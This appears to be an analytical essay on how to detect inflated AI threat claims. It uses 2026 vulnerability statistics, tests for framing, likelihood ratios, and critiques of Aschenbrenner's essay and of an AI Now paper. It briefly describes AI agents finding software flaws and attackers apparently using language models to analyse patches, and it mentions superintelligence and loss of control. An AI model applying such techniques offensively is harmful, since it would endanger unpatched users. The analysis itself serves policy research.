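Software flaws are one AI-related danger that people can count. Official registers had added more than 100,000 of them by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to the security firm VulnCheck, which credits AI with most of the discoveries (Loupia 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Yet attackers have exploited only about 1.4 percent of the flaws, a share that has held steady this year (VulnCheck figures in Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

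Other sources count exploited flaws in different ways. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's analysts found 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) covers a study of CISA's catalog of exploited flaws. VulnCheck's own half-year report, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), also measures how quickly attacks begin.

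| Count | Periods compared | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws (Cornelißen) | 48,150 in 2025; 97,664 by November 14, 2026 | 103% |
| Exploited flaws per month (Greig) | 10.6 in 2025; 17.6 from January to August 2026 | 67% |
| Additions to CISA's catalog of exploited flaws (Hinton) | Year on year | 37% |
| Additions to VulnCheck's catalog of exploited flaws (Garrity) | Second half of 2025; first half of 2026 | 10% |
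| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication (Garrity) | 194 in the first half of 2025; about 200 in the first half of 2026 | 3% |

These figures support concern, because every count rose and the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But it would be an exaggeration to write that the danger had doubled because recorded flaws had doubled, since attackers exploit few of them. According to Hinton, Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one. Of 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general.

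Changes in record-keeping account for some of the rise in recorded flaws. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that two large catalogers have been filling in old records. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because more organizations can now register flaws, which inflates the recorded total without changing the number exploited. The 1.4 percent is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the average flaw is.

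The totals for exploited vulnerabilities also need checking. Cornelißen gives 1,363 for 2026 by mid-November, but Garrity counted 495 in the first half of the year. Zero Day Clock, which combines VulnCheck's catalog with several others, had 674 after eight months. Either attacks surged in the fall or the sources use different counting rules.

None of these counts identifies the attackers. The counts would justify a governance researcher writing more about cybersecurity in 2026, but they are not evidence that China was winning an AI race.

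### Five tests

A researcher has to look for signs in the texts themselves when nobody can count the dangers. Five tests can help, though each has a weakness.

A reader can start by checking whether a text explains how the harm would happen and how likely it is. Google's analysts, for example, think attackers may be using language models to compare old and new versions of a program, work out what a patch repaired, and attack customers who have not installed the patch. Greig reports that after an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, the analysts saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. The claim "China will use AI to dominate us" gives neither a mechanism nor a probability. Estimating each step separately helps because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. If the theft of a model is 50 percent likely, military use after a theft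 40 percent, and a decisive effect after that 10 percent, the whole chain is 2 percent likely. This test can mislead because authors can invent numbers, and an honest author may refuse to give one for an event with no precedent.

A second test is whether the security language came before or after the evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its program for finding software flaws with AI, and warned that such tools could help attackers hijack systems and steal data. Garrity found that by the middle of the year only 126 of the program's more than 23,000 reported findings had become published flaws, and attackers had exploited one. The warning came before most evidence of harm, but a warning has to come early to be useful. Brundage and colleagues described automated hacking in 2018, and their report now looks more like foresight than exaggeration.

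Authors reveal more by how they respond to evidence that a threat is smaller than they claimed. Garrity concluded that warnings about AI-assisted discovery were overhyped relative to the available evidence, though the risk was real. A researcher who had predicted a wave of attacks could respond by softening the next paper or by explaining why the data came too early to be reassuring. Some arguments allow neither response. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. A writer could call for a race at 9 percent to protect the lead, and at 2 percent because the lead is vanishing. A conclusion that would hold at any gap is not based on the gap. But an author may have good reasons to distrust a lower estimate. Garrity also warns that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, and Google's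 higher count in September suggests that waiting for more data was reasonable.

An author may also describe the danger differently to different audiences. A researcher could compare what OpenAI told European regulators in 2025 with its submission to the White House that year, which referred to China at least 30 times. Incompatible claims are stronger evidence of framing than differences in emphasis, which mean little because a consultation on export controls calls for more about China than one on child safety. If a company told Congress that Chinese rivals were months behind and told investors that it had a lead of several years, it probably chose at least one of those claims for effect. But people change their minds between speeches, and private briefings, where the differences may be largest, leave no public record.

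Finally, the proposed measure should fit the stated threat. A June 2026 CISA directive that Cornelißen describes fits closely. It has federal agencies ask whether a flawed system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw. Deregulation is a poor fit for several of the dangers its supporters cite, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. If the fear is that AI will help small groups make biological weapons, dropping the rules for screening DNA orders makes an attack easier, whichever country leads in AI. Supporters might reply that a country that falls behind will have no influence over anyone's safeguards. A bad fit is only weak evidence that the author exaggerated the danger, because people often propose bad solutions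 to real problems.

### How much a test result should count

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by comparing how probable a result is under two explanations:

Likelihood ratio = P(result if mainly the framing changed) / P(result if mainly the danger grew)

The percentages below are invented.

| Result | If mainly the framing changed | If mainly the danger grew | Likelihood ratio |
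|---|---|---|---|
| Security language increases | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| The language persists after experts cut their estimate of the threat | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
| The language softens after experts cut their estimate | 30% | 80% | 0.375 |

An increase in security language does not help distinguish framing from a real change in the danger, because it is equally likely under both explanations. Language that persists after a cut favors framing by 3.5 to 1, while language that softens favors a real change by about 2.7 to 1.

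A reader multiplies the ratio by their prior odds. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would raise the probability of framing from 50 to 78 percent after seeing the language persist. Someone who started at 20 percent would move to 47 percent. Both should move toward framing, but they could still disagree about which explanation is more likely.

The result is only as reliable as the percentages used. If half of honest analysts would also keep their language after the threat estimate was lowered, because they doubted the new estimate, the ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.4. Past scares could supply better percentages than intuition does. In the late 1950s, for example, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and satellite photographs later showed that it was behind. Researchers could count how many analysts changed their language afterward.

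Likelihood ratios from several tests can be multiplied only if the results are independent under each explanation. If a text also proposed a measure that did not fit the threat, and that result had a ratio of 2, multiplying would raise the ratio from 3.5 to 7. But a careless author might fail both tests for the same reason, and then 7 would be too high. Both explanations may also be partly true, as they probably are for cybersecurity in 2026, so it is better to test particular claims than to judge the whole field at once.

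### The tests applied to *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay is hard to classify because it both makes a detailed forecast and campaigns for a policy. He predicts that AI systems will take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He concludes that the United States must win the race to build it, and he expects the government to take charge through a program he calls the Project.

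The security framing in Aschenbrenner's essay is easy to code. The essay refers to national security 31 times and to humanity six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China and only one clearly means a danger to humanity from AI itself. These counts show which danger he stressed, but not whether he was right to stress it.

Aschenbrenner worries most that China or another adversary will steal a model able to automate AI research just before progress accelerates, and the essay explains clearly how each step would lead to the next. It is weaker on probability, because it argues mostly from trends and scenarios and gives no overall estimate of how likely such a theft or a Chinese victory is.

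The June 2026 order that gave the NSA a role in choosing which models to test partly matches Aschenbrenner's earlier forecast of government involvement. But the match is not good evidence of foresight, because he wrote to influence officials and may have helped bring the order about. To find out whether he softens his language or varies it by audience, a researcher would need his later writing and what he tells officials and his firm's investors.

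Some of his proposals fit the threats he describes better than others. Tighter security at AI companies is a direct response to theft. A national race is a less obvious response to the loss of control over AI, which he also fears. He argues that a country with a lead of one or two years could spend perhaps six extra months on safety at the critical moment, which it couldn't do with a lead of only one or two months.

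Critics who draw on Nathan Sears's work on dangers to humanity doubt that a government would use its lead this way. They argue that officials who see a technology as a matter of national survival tend to keep racing even when no rival is close. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after learning that Germany was nowhere near having one. If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner believes, a rival would also have a reason to attack before anyone finished building it.

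The critics' best point is about Aschenbrenner's dismissal of a pause in AI development as "clearly not the way". He uses the rivalry with China as a reason not to pause, and he uses the rejection of a pause to support treating AI as a national contest. This is close to the circular reasoning on Kaufmann's list.

Sears's evidence supports the critics less firmly than they suggest. He examined ten issues, from atomic energy in the 1940s to biodiversity loss, and found at least partial success on some, including the ozone hole and biological weapons. But he defines failed macrosecuritization as not getting states to do enough about the danger, so failure leaves people unsafe by definition. The claim that national framing caused the failures needs evidence, because great powers may simply adopt that framing on problems where cooperation was already hardest.

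The best defense of Aschenbrenner is that neglected alternatives are not necessarily better. If governments will not agree to a pause or a treaty, an American lead with good security may be the safest option left, and security officials may be the people to persuade. This defense depends on whether China would keep an agreement, and on whether researchers could make superintelligence safe in the months that a lead would give them. Aschenbrenner is confident that they could, but many people who worry about AI catastrophe are not.

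The essay therefore contains a serious assessment of the threat of theft and a claim, with much less support, that a national race is the only response. A coder who had to give the whole text one label could not record that difference.

### Race claims and safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an AI race with China has consequences whether or not the race is real. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They accuse AI companies and safety organizations of using the supposed race to justify putting AI into military systems under weaker safety standards than other equipment must meet.

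Engineers of dangerous systems normally start from a risk threshold, a level of risk above which someone has to act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people. Engineers also rate safety equipment on a four-level scale, and the strictest level allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment is needed. AI companies' safety frameworks set goals such as not causing "large-scale catastrophe" but give no comparable number.

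The companies have also borrowed the term "safety case", which traditionally means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that officials who recognize the term will approve systems that do not meet the military standard behind it.

The paper's evidence on terminology is strong because it quotes the companies' own documents. Its evidence that race language caused standards to fall is weaker. The paper describes a Pentagon task force that evaluated AI models' general capabilities instead of their fitness for specific missions, and that ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. It also quotes Vice President Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety". These examples show that race language and loose testing occurred together, but the loose testing could have other causes. Companies have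 commercial reasons to prefer loose tests, and a general-purpose model is hard to test against requirements written for one use. The deadliest examples in the paper come from Israel's war in Gaza, where a race with China is an unlikely explanation.

Starr developed his methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, so the race did not prevent stricter analysis of risk. Khlaaf and Myers West reasonably take this as proof that today's shortcuts are unnecessary. It also suggests that rivalry alone does not explain the shortcuts.

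As the pair point out, nobody has agreed on standards for AI, so it is hard to establish that anyone lowered them. They compare AI with nuclear power and aviation rather than with an earlier, stricter rule for AI. A more direct test would count how often the military waived safety requirements before and after talk of an AI race spread. Suppose waivers rose from 10 to 30 percent of AI systems and from 10 to 28 percent of other software. Claims about a race would then probably account for only about two percentage points of the 20-point rise for AI. The argument would be much stronger if waivers for other software had stayed at 10 percent and the memos approving the AI waivers cited China.

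The paper treats claims about AI models' dangerous capabilities as speculative, which is now out of date. The BeyondTrust case shows that an AI agent can find a serious flaw on its own, so tests of hacking ability measure a real capability. But the paper is still right that these tests cannot show whether a targeting system is safe to use.

Khlaaf and Myers West criticize race claims, but they also argue from national security, warning that unreliable AI would leave American military systems open to adversaries. A count by topic would therefore class their criticism as security research. They propose keeping existing military standards and agreeing on thresholds democratically, which fits the danger they describe. They acknowledge that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades, which anyone who believed in the race would consider too slow.

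### Values, secrets and blind coding

People can agree on every probability and still disagree about how much alarm a threat deserves. Starr described a way of valuing harm in which one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. Similarly, a 1 percent chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as the certainty of 10,000 deaths, but someone who worries about extinction may care much more about the first without exaggerating the danger. Coders should therefore record an author's estimate of the danger separately from the importance the author gives it. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide which are acceptable, and Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of making both judgments themselves.

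Secrecy causes a different problem because it prevents outsiders from checking the estimates. Companies keep model details confidential, and armed forces classify how they use the models. When Garrity wrote, Anthropic's public ledger had 1,611 entries for the 23,019 findings it had reported, so outsiders could look up about 7 percent. Some of that secrecy is sensible, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. A researcher with a security clearance may have good grounds for strong language but be unable to cite them, and so would do badly on the test of mechanism and probability. But the Bush administration also relied on secret intelligence about Iraq, so appealing to secret evidence should not be enough to pass the test.

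As with ambiguous papers and untraceable alumni, a study could report a range for the share of claims that are inflated. If public evidence supports 50 of 100 strong claims about threats and does not support 20, and the other 30 rely on classified information, then between 20 and 50 percent are inflated. Later declassification might narrow the range.

The definitions of threat inflation also depend on a disinterested expert, and AI policy has few of them. A practical substitute is two coders with opposing views, such as one who shares Jacobin's view of CSET and one who used to work there. An assistant removes names, employers and dates from each paper and gives both coders the evidence that was public when the author wrote it. Otherwise, they might judge a warning from April by what happened in September.

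The coders estimate the danger before they read the paper. Suppose the paper is about an AI-assisted attack that blacks out a major city within five years. The critic puts the chance at 1 to 5 percent and the former CSET employee at 5 to 20 percent. If the paper treats the attack as almost certain, both coders can call that an exaggeration even though their estimates differ. If the paper puts the chance at 15 percent, only the former CSET employee would accept it, and the study should report the claim as disputed.

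The assistant can also replace "China" with "another country" in half of the copies and give the two versions to different pairs of coders. If coders consistently rate the same argument and evidence differently when China is named, the name is influencing them. Blinding will not work for famous texts, because most people in AI policy would recognize *Situational Awareness* from a paragraph. Coders should report which texts they recognized, so that the researcher can check whether the results change without those texts.
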